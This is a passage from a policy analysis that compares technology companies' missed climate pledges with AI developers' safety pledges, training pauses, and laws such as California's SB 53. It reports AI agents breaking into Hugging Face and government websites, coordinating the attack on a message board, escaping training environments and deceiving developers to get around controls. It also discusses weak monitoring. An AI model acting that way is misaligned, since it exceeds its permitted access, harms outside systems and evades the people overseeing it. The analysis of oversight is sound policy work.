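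| Pause or delay | Length | Reason | Required by an earlier pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Largely, under the Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | Not clearly |
| OpenAI: its largest planned run | Until 28 August | The breach, and concern about more capable models | Partly |
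| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | Not clearly; the framework calls for a review |
| Anthropic: pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November | A higher standard it had just set itself | No |

OpenAI's Astra pause in early August comes closest to a binding limit. The company had written the threshold more than a year earlier, and when its tests suggested that Astra might have crossed it, the company stopped work that lacked the required protection. Waiting for certainty would have been easier. The pause is evidence that a safety policy can affect a developer's behaviour when a valuable model is at stake.

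Even so, OpenAI wrote the new security requirements itself and decided when its work met them. It continued the development work on Astra that met those requirements. OpenAI hasn't said when it specified a Critical standard, and whether it kept the promise to "halt further development" depends on that date. Its August announcements cited its framework but not the promise it had made in Seoul.

The other pauses depended more on the companies' judgment. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, its framework calls for it to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In September it went further. Anthropic likewise chose a stricter standard and delayed training to meet it. Both decisions count in the companies' favour, but the companies remain free to speed up again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards,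 told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions".

The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. A model that escapes its training environment threatens OpenAI's own systems, and Anthropic gains from protecting its weights against theft whatever its rivals do.

Amodei says leading American developers can be a few months apart, and none of the completed pauses lasted that long. OpenAI stopped some of its work for two weeks and then for eleven days, and Anthropic has planned a delay of at least six weeks while continuing its other research. The pauses show that developers will give up some time for safety when the loss is small or a failure has frightened them, but not yet that a developer would obey its own rule if that meant letting a rival overtake it.

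## How far does the climate record carry over to safety pledges?

The companies that made climate pledges faced rising costs for several years and let their emissions grow. This suggests that safety pledges may fail too, but the comparison is uncertain because no AI developer has yet had to choose between obeying its own safety rule and letting a rival overtake it.

But the two groups contain mostly different companies. The best-known safety policies come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and only Google among them also set a climate target. Anthropic has joined Frontier, a carbon-removal coalition, but Raimonde and Maxwell found that neither it nor OpenAI had made a net-zero pledge.

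The overlap between the companies that made climate pledges and those that made safety pledges varies by safety pledge. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* lists all four climate pledgers among the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Two years later, only Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

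Google's climate record is therefore direct evidence of how Google treats its promises. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the record matters only if it supports a more general claim, that competition leads any company to abandon expensive voluntary limits.

### Who has made the comparison?

Few writers have compared companies' climate pledges with their safety pledges. Most who bring climate change into the debate about AI focus on governments or campaigners.

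The *Resources* article *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* calls AI "like climate change on steroids", because its risks are also global and perhaps irreversible but could arrive within years. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into another company's systems, so the article overstates its case when it argues that no company has an incentive to slow down without federal rules. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares AI summits with the UN climate conferences. *Future trends global AI governance*, a book chapter from Purdue University, uses climate policy as one of four models for governing AI, along with aviation, organic food and open-source software.

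A 2023 commentary in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, addresses the question more directly. It calls the White House commitments "more like a joke" and predicts that companies will interpret them loosely whenever keeping them would mean losing money to competitors. But its climate example is about countries, namely the Paris accord and the rivalry between the United States and China. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer and activist Naomi Klein argues that the "arms race" model of AI development is "fundamentally incompatible with sustainability goals". Klein is discussing the race's effect on the climate, but the same argument would apply to any limit that slows a company down.

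*Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has worked on climate change for most of their career, is the most careful discussion of where the comparison fails. It points out that the world has billions of emitters but only a handful of leading AI developers, which might make AI the easier problem to solve. It also argues that AI could be harder, because restraint is harder to argue for when people expect large benefits, including medical ones such as a cure for cancer, which nobody claimed fossil fuels would provide.

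Both points are about society as a whole. Whether a particular company keeps a pledge depends more on the pledge's terms and what the company would lose by keeping it.

### Six differences between the pledges

| | Climate pledges | Safety pledges | Are safety pledges more likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a breach | Tonnes, reported every year | Tests and judgement, mostly by the company itself | Less likely |
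| Cost as the business grows | Rises with construction and electricity use | Rises slowly for testing, then jumps at a capability threshold | More likely for testing, less likely for pauses |
| Who bears the harm | People everywhere, over decades | Mostly outsiders, but sometimes the company too | More likely |
| Form of the limit | A total due in 2030 or 2040 | A condition on the next model | More likely while in force, but easier to lose to a rewrite |
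| Can one company meet it alone? | Only with cleaner grids and suppliers, or slower growth | Usually, but the benefit depends on rivals | More likely for testing, less likely for pauses |
| Identity and staff | Secondary to the business | Central at Anthropic, less so elsewhere | Slightly more likely at some developers |

Climate pledges are easier to measure than safety pledges, although people disagree about how to count emissions. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is still no standard way to measure the emissions from training AI models. Even so, Microsoft's emissions have risen since 2020 by every published method.

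Model risk has no unit comparable to the tonne of emissions. Wang and colleagues could judge the White House commitments only by what companies had disclosed. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told TIME that AI models are improving faster than the techniques for judging and reducing their dangers (Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

A company that misses a climate target finds out when it adds up its emissions, but an AI developer may not know that its safeguards have failed. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that the company did not notice at the time.

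A limit on total emissions costs more to meet as a company grows. Gulf Times' *Researchers tech giants net zero goals verge on fantasy* reports that electricity use doubled at some large technology companies within three or four years and tripled at others. A company that triples its electricity use has to find three times as much clean power just to keep the same share of its electricity clean.

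Safety testing is different because a growing developer can spread the cost over more customers. Suppose outside testing costs $50 million per model. That is 5% of a year's sales for a model that brings in $1 billion, but 0.5% for one that brings in $10 billion. Growth doesn't shrink the relative cost of a pause, because a three-month delay postpones a quarter of a year's sales in both cases.

The cost of safeguards also rises sharply when a model crosses a capability threshold. GovAI reports Anthropic's own argument that this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Climate targets leave less room for this, because a company can choose a favourable method of counting emissions but can't claim that its data centres used no electricity.

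Safety pledges have a clear advantage over climate pledges in who bears the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre in Iowa does almost no damage to the company that owns the site. In a chapter for a coalition's report, Joshi (2026) attributes 310 million tonnes of extra emissions to big technology companies' failure to meet their climate promises. He made the estimate before Meta published its figures for 2025, so the total may change. The people who suffer from the resulting heat and floods are mostly not the companies' customers or shareholders.

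An AI accident can hurt the developer directly. An AI model that escapes from a test can damage the developer's own systems, and customers may leave after a public failure. In the two-firm model, this makes b larger, so a company will tolerate more race pressure before it breaks its limit. This protection is weaker when the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, as it would if a customer used an AI model to help make a biological weapon.

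The form of the limit matters at least as much. A target for 2030 lets a company build now and plan to cut emissions later. Google could open a data centre in 2024 without showing that it was on course to halve its emissions, and each year that emissions grew made the remaining cuts steeper. A rule against releasing the next model until its safeguards are ready can't be put off in this way. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to delay the release, change the rule or break it.

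That makes such a rule more likely to affect what a company does, but it also gives the company a reason to change the rule before it applies. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before facing its most demanding part. Leaving a distant target in an annual report places almost no burden on a company, which may be why three of the four technology companies still stand by theirs.

Anthropic's current policy has become more like a climate pledge in this respect, because it replaced some conditions with non-binding public goals. According to GovAI, Anthropic accepts that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but it can miss one and still release the model.

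*Notes from the other existential risk* describes another problem with thresholds. Climate campaigners came to treat 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. Similarly, if an AI developer announces that it has crossed a capability threshold and nothing visible happens, outsiders may pay less attention to the next announcement, even if the danger is greater.

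A single company can keep most safety promises without much help. It can test a model, restrict access to it or stop training, whereas Google can't clean up the grid in Taiwan. But companies would probably need government help to protect against the most capable state hackers. Technology companies could have met their climate limits by building less, so their dependence on grids and suppliers is only a partial excuse.

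A company acting alone is more likely to achieve something by cutting its emissions than by pausing AI development. If Microsoft avoids a million tonnes of emissions, the atmosphere contains a million tonnes less, unless some of its customers move to a dirtier rival. If Anthropic pauses and a rival trains an equally dangerous model, the public may be no safer. Competition therefore gives a developer a stronger argument for abandoning a pause than for missing an emissions target. That argument doesn't apply to every safeguard, because a developer that stops its own agents from breaking into other companies' systems prevents those break-ins whatever its rivals do.

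A handful of AI developers should find it easier to agree on a common limit than billions of emitters would. So far, the developers have agreed on little that would restrain them. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Staff can put pressure on a company over either kind of pledge. Morris (2025) notes in *Big Tech's artificial solutions to the climate crisis* that Amazon made its 2019 climate pledge in response to pressure from employees, thousands of whom joined a walkout. Yet Amazon was not founded to reduce emissions, and it can give customers next-day delivery without a climate target.

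Safety is much closer to the purpose of some AI developers than climate is. According to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 partly because he thought it was putting commercialisation and speed ahead of safety. A company with that history has more to lose by breaking a safety promise, including employees who joined because of it.

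But Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and The Star reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement in 2024. A strong safety identity can even make a pause harder to justify, because leaders who believe they are more careful than their rivals can tell themselves and their staff that falling behind would make the world more dangerous. The same argument wouldn't work for a climate pledge, since no executive could plausibly say that Google has to emit more carbon to stop a less responsible company from emitting it.

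### The best case on each side

The strongest reason to apply the climate lesson to AI safety is that the climate pledges were easier to keep. Their targets had dates and numbers, and outsiders could check progress every year. The companies were among the richest in the world, and they could buy wind and solar power that already worked. Their emissions still rose by more than half. Safety pledges depend on uncertain tests and on safeguards that nobody has built yet, so they should be easier to abandon.

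Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reaches a similar conclusion without using the climate record. She argues that the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the money at stake. She considers the results predictable when companies write their own safety rules and then judge whether they have followed them, and doesn't blame negligent people.

This argument assumes that measurement helped keep companies to their climate pledges, but it may have done little. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that visibly missed their 2020 targets faced almost no penalty. If outsiders don't react to clear failures, a visible failure hurts a company no more than a hidden one, and the difficulty of measuring model risk matters less than it seems. That difficulty would matter a great deal if customers, courts or rivals did respond, because they would first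 have to know that a company had broken its promise.

The best argument on the other side is that the climate record never tested the kind of limit that matters most for AI. The companies never made construction conditional on meeting their climate goals, so no executive had to stop building because emissions were too high. Nor did the companies expect their emissions to damage their own business. A safety policy can require a developer to stop before its next step, and the developer may want to stop if the alternative is a model that attacks the developer's network. Both reasons to stop applied when OpenAI paused its work on Astra in August 2026.

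The weakness is that developers can remove the condition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that some developers that weakened their pause pledges cited conditions tied to competitors' actions. Self-interest also addresses only part of the danger. It gives OpenAI a good reason to contain its agents, but less reason to hold back a profitable model that might help a stranger commit a crime.

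Each argument is right about a different kind of promise. The climate record is a poor guide to whether companies will keep promises about testing and security against accidents or theft, because these measures cost relatively little or protect the developer itself. It is a better guide to whether a company will keep a promise to hold back a valuable model while a rival is close behind. Keeping such a promise, like meeting an absolute emissions limit, costs the company a lot and brings most of the benefits to other people. A rival can also cancel out the benefit of a safety pause, which was not true of the climate pledges.

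### How much evidence are four retreats?

Four companies are off track on their climate pledges. This suggests that race pressure undermines costly pledges, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the four companies fell behind for separate reasons.

Suppose a company misses its pledge with probability 0.9 if race pressure leads companies to break costly pledges, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Someone undecided starts by giving each view a 50% probability. One miss multiplies the odds in favour of the race-pressure view by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, which raises its probability to about 64%. If four companies miss independently, the odds are multiplied by 1.8 four times, to about 10.5 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

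If one shared cause made all four companies miss, the last three misses add no evidence, because anyone who knew of the cause and saw the first miss would already have expected the others. The odds then rise only once, and the probability stays at about 64%.

The probability is closer to 64% than to 91% because the four cases are not fully independent. All four companies expanded for the same AI boom, in the same years, and faced the same slow grids and the same political shift in the United States. Rivalry is also a shared cause, because each company fears competition from the others. But Meta had no cloud customers waiting for capacity, and Amazon runs a delivery business. If those differences make the four cases count as two independent ones, the probability is 76%.

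These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often companies miss such pledges with and without race pressure. The result is also sensitive to the chance of a miss without race pressure, which could be high because rapid growth in demand could have pushed emissions above the targets even without rivals. If that chance were 0.8 instead of 0.5, one shared miss would raise the probability to just 53%, and four independent misses would raise it to 62%. If it were 0.28, roughly the failure rate implied by Jiang and colleagues' results, a single miss would raise the probability to 76%. But the targets in that study were much easier than net zero, so 0.28 is probably too low.

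The word "miss" is generous as well. Most of the targets are not yet due, and Amazon has no limit to exceed before 2040.

The climate record changes a forecast about AI safety less than it changes confidence in the general view that race pressure usually defeats costly pledges. Suppose a costly safety pledge has an 80% chance of failing if that view is true and a 50% chance if it's false. Before looking at the climate record, someone who gives the view even odds would put the pledge's chance of failure at 65%. Raising their confidence in the view to 64% raises that forecast to only 69%. Even at 91% confidence, the forecast would be 77%.

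The safety policies are more direct evidence, but their failures aren't independent either. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many modelled on it. If three developers weakened their policies because a fourth had done so, that would be better evidence of the fourth's influence than of how each of the three responds to competition.

A kept pledge would be much more informative. In the original example, a company under race pressure keeps a costly pledge 10% of the time if the race-pressure view is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. One such case would divide the odds that the view is right by five, lowering its probability from 64% to about 26%. Annual matching of electricity use doesn't qualify because it was too cheap and flexible, and the AI pauses of 2026 don't qualify because they were too short to let a rival overtake.

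## What would make a voluntary limit hold?

In the two-firm model, both firms keep their limit if they would lose slightly more than they gain by breaking it. Governments can increase that loss with fines, outside inspectors can make a breach harder to hide, and rivals can agree to the same limit. A company can also choose a less demanding limit that it is more likely to keep. Chemical makers and nuclear plant operators tried some of these measures decades ago, with very different results.

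### The chemical industry's programme

Responsible Care began in October 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and ruined the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices between them. But each company chose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

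Each member graded its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. King and Lenox used the toxic-emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and compared each plant's emissions with that estimate.

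The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and polluted more than others in the same line of business. Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but the difference stopped being statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' progress, but weak evidence that it slowed them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them appear to pollute more at the start.

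The comparison with non-members shows why a company's progress is poor evidence that its pledge caused it. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care would have seemed to work to anyone who looked only at its members' emissions.

King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen", because it made careless companies look like careful ones. A frontier safety policy could do the same. By GovAI's count, a dozen developers now have one, so a customer can infer little about how careful a developer is just from the fact that it has published a policy. Free riding is another problem. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company less reason to do its share.

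The chemical industry eventually added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, the study had a direct role in improving the programme. So a weak voluntary scheme can become stronger, but this one took more than a decade.

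### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO's visiting teams include experienced staff from other plants. When a team finds a serious gap, it documents the gap and its causes, then works with the plant to close it, an INPO representative explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

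GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the operators. INPO could still pressure them. An industry presentation hosted by the think tank CSIS describes how INPO could take a problem to a company's board, force changes in its leadership and press it to shut a plant. INPO also graded plants, and a poor grade affected an operator's insurance. When some members challenged INPO in its first five years, the industry responded by giving it more authority.

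A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, stood behind INPO. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to the presentation, output also rose, from 63% of the maximum at a typical plant in the 1980s to an average of around 90% at American plants in recent decades. But output is only an indirect measure of safety, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. Researchers also can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care, because essentially every American operator belongs to INPO.

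Membership in INPO is voluntary in theory, but the nuclear commentator Devanney writes that a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, also makes operators share the cost of a major accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI safety policies in late 2026 |
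|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Mostly the company, with some invited reviewers |
| What happens to a company that falls short | Expulsion, never used | Worse insurance terms, pressure on its board, a report to the regulator | Possible fines |
| What the public sees | Emissions, because of a separate law | Very little | Reports with redactions |
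| Pressure from rivals | Ordinary | Low | Very high |

The last row shows why INPO is hard to copy. As King and Lenox note, government regulation reduced competition between the operators. Most sold power to customers in their own territory, so an operator that shut a plant for repairs lost money but kept its customers. An AI developer that pauses to fix a safety problem may lose customers permanently. It also has more to fear from peer inspectors, who would see the methods behind its lead.

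A government could still copy the shared liability. Suppose a law made five developers split any damages above $1 billion from an AI accident. If one of them caused $11 billion in damage, each would pay $2 billion of the $10 billion excess. All five would want to know how carefully the others were testing, and an insurer could charge the careless ones more.

Operators speak openly to INPO's inspectors partly because the reports are confidential, but this secrecy also has a drawback. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico objects that INPO creates no public record of the kind the regulator must keep. Supporters of the model have not presented it as a replacement for law. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims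 Journal (2010).

### What the law now requires of AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, turned safety policies into legal obligations when it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must then follow that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so.

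SB 53 lets a company set its own limits and weaken them later. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and nothing in it prevented the change. It does forbid a company from keeping a strict policy on its website while following a looser one in practice.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows the Californian model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

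The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own policies say. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing it is optional, and Meta refused. A company that signs must decide in advance which risks it would accept, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles the old pause commitments, except that a regulator oversees the company, which still makes the first judgement.

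| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| May a company weaken its own policy? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but the Act's duties remain |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
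| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used it | Optional | Normally required of signatories |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small compared with what a developer can gain by breaking a limit. Suppose a company with $10 billion in yearly sales would lose 1% of that, $100 million, by waiting a month for safeguards. A fine of $1 million would hardly affect its decision, but the European maximum of $300 million could. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its top penalty from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, but even that would have been only a tenth of the loss in this example.

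Lawmakers also removed a stronger check. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

A fine can still matter beyond its size because it would come with a public court ruling that the developer broke its own safety policy. Customers or staff might react more strongly to that ruling than to a critic's complaint. The missed climate targets of 2020 give some reason to doubt this, but no court had ruled on those.

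### The first tests of California's law

The first alleged breach came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive their developers or sabotage safety research. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

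OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that this one couldn't. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" about this and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. It also had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxies. A lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, said he didn't find the text ambiguous.

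Only the state Attorney General can sue under this part of the law, and the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case since. Without a ruling, developers don't know whether they can wait until the day they release a model to decide what an unclear rule means. If they can, the duty to comply is much weaker than it looks.

The dispute also shows that a law binding companies to whatever they write encourages them to promise less, unless it also sets a minimum. OpenAI was exposed to the complaint because it had promised a specific safeguard. If its framework had promised only "appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had little to allege. Rather than promise less, companies can keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from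 its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has made a similar division.

A second test came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of the break-in from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

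SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident. According to the legal research group LawAI, three clearly didn't apply to the break-in, since they require death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the break-in might meet part of that definition but doubts that it meets all of it. The European code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one died.

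Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his broader bill in 2024. OpenAI now agrees that SB 53 is too weak. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company changed its position in August, and that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes by their own models. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that by mid-September Newsom had signed new bills on independent audits.

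### How climate rules compare

Climate law has concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 253, passed in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026, and scope 3 from 2027. The maximum fine is $500,000 a year. The law doesn't require companies to set or meet emissions targets. Under SB 53, by contrast, an AI developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If the same rule applied to climate pledges, Microsoft could still drop its hourly matching goal, but it would have to announce and justify the change within a month.

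Climate rules are stronger on measurement. SB 253 requires companies to follow the GHG Protocol, which gives a private standard legal force. The proposed revision of the protocol's scope 2 rules would remove some of the choices that make market-based figures so flexible. A company could count a clean-energy certificate only if the power was generated in the same hour the company used electricity, and on a grid that could deliver it to the company. The drafts include exemptions for smaller companies and possible relief for contracts already signed.

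AI safety has no equivalent of the GHG Protocol, and existing rules only partly cover AI's environmental effects. Axios reports that no law requires companies to disclose many details, such as how much water and power individual data centres use. Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-founded a firm that advises companies on the subject, expects pressure to come from their customers. "I don't think anything regulatory is going to happen soon," he said.

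### What outside reviewers find

King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties. Outsiders have less reason than a trade association to protect the association's members, but they need enough information to recognise a breach. METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show what outsiders can learn about an AI developer.

On 20 October METR published its review of what Anthropic's August Risk Report said about misalignment. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will stop applying as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods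 would have detected a higher risk.

METR also saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Some of these examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic, even if every sentence in it was true.

In November, METR reported that the same Risk Report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The public has to take the estimate largely on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

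Redaction can be legitimate, since describing a gap in monitoring could help a thief. SB 53 allows redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. An outside reviewer who sees the full text can at least tell the public whether the redacted parts change the conclusion.

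METR is well informed, but it depends on Anthropic for access and can't penalise anyone. California's Attorney General can seek penalties but has much less information. INPO worked because it knew the plants it inspected and could report to a regulator that could close them. A law could create a similar arrangement for AI by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to report serious problems to the state.

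### Limits that bind every developer

Only a limit that also applies to a company's rivals can remove race pressure. If an outside reviewer honestly reports that the company needs to slow down, its rivals can still keep going. In September 2026, three state lawmakers, including Wiener, asked the leading developers to set up an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

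A private pact would face the legal problem that hampered Responsible Care. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models and to punish whichever released first, a court might treat them as competitors conspiring to restrict supply. An agreement to share test methods would carry less legal risk. A government could solve the problem by authorising the pact to delay models or by imposing the limit itself.

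On 30 November 2026 the heads of both companies proposed limits for the whole industry. In the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and it would let the government block a risky training run. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

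Such a law would remove much of the competitive pressure on American companies. Suppose OpenAI finishes a much stronger model in March and Anthropic finishes one in April. With a 90-day wait, OpenAI could use its model for research from June and Anthropic from July, so OpenAI would keep its one-month lead. But a foreign developer not covered by the law could use the time to catch up. The wait is easier to enforce than a judgement about whether a model is safe, though inspectors would need access to a company's internal systems to check that nobody was using the model early.

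David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company would shape the rules for its own benefit. The objection has some force, because large companies can afford testing that might bankrupt a small one, and a rule that slows everybody helps whoever is ahead. But lawmakers can limit the first problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does, and Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own research. Both an honest company under race pressure and a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would ask for common rules, so the details of the rules are better evidence of whether they are bad than the request is.

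Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit in steps. To pass each step, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between four equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number. AI safety has lacked such a measure, while climate pledges can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

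Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers might also rely more on reinforcement learning. A company could stop improving its model's text prediction just short of the limit, then train it by trial and error to write software or break into computers. The model would become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed within the limit. The climate pledges had the same weakness because a company could improve its market-based figure by buying certificates. An agreement would probably need several measures, and someone other than the developers to change them when companies learned to get around them.

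California may soon test whether the companies will accept a binding limit. At the start of December, the state's Attorney General and a senator introduced a bill to slow the fastest AI advances (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can spend on AI that improves itself, and require monthly, independently verified safety reports. The state would adjust the caps every quarter. A developer with 100,000 chips and a 20% cap could use 20,000 of them for this research, but regulators would have to stop it from classifying any further self-improvement research as product development.

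GovAI argued in the spring that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic must, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals are a step in that direction.

### Limits a company can afford to keep

Until such laws exist, a company can make its promises easier to keep. The technology companies kept annual matching because it was flexible and useful to them. A developer could likewise choose limits whose cost grows no faster than its sales. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic could also commit to working with outside reviewers, which would encourage new review organisations to form.

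A modest promise can achieve more than an ambitious one if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of keeping a promise to pause for 90 days and a 90% chance of keeping a promise to wait 14 days. The expected delay is 9 days for the longer promise and 12.6 for the shorter one. But if engineers need two months to fix a dangerous flaw, the 14-day wait is no use by itself, even if the company keeps to it. Modest limits suit routine precautions such as testing and monitoring, but they can't replace a rule for the rare case in which a company ought to stop for months.

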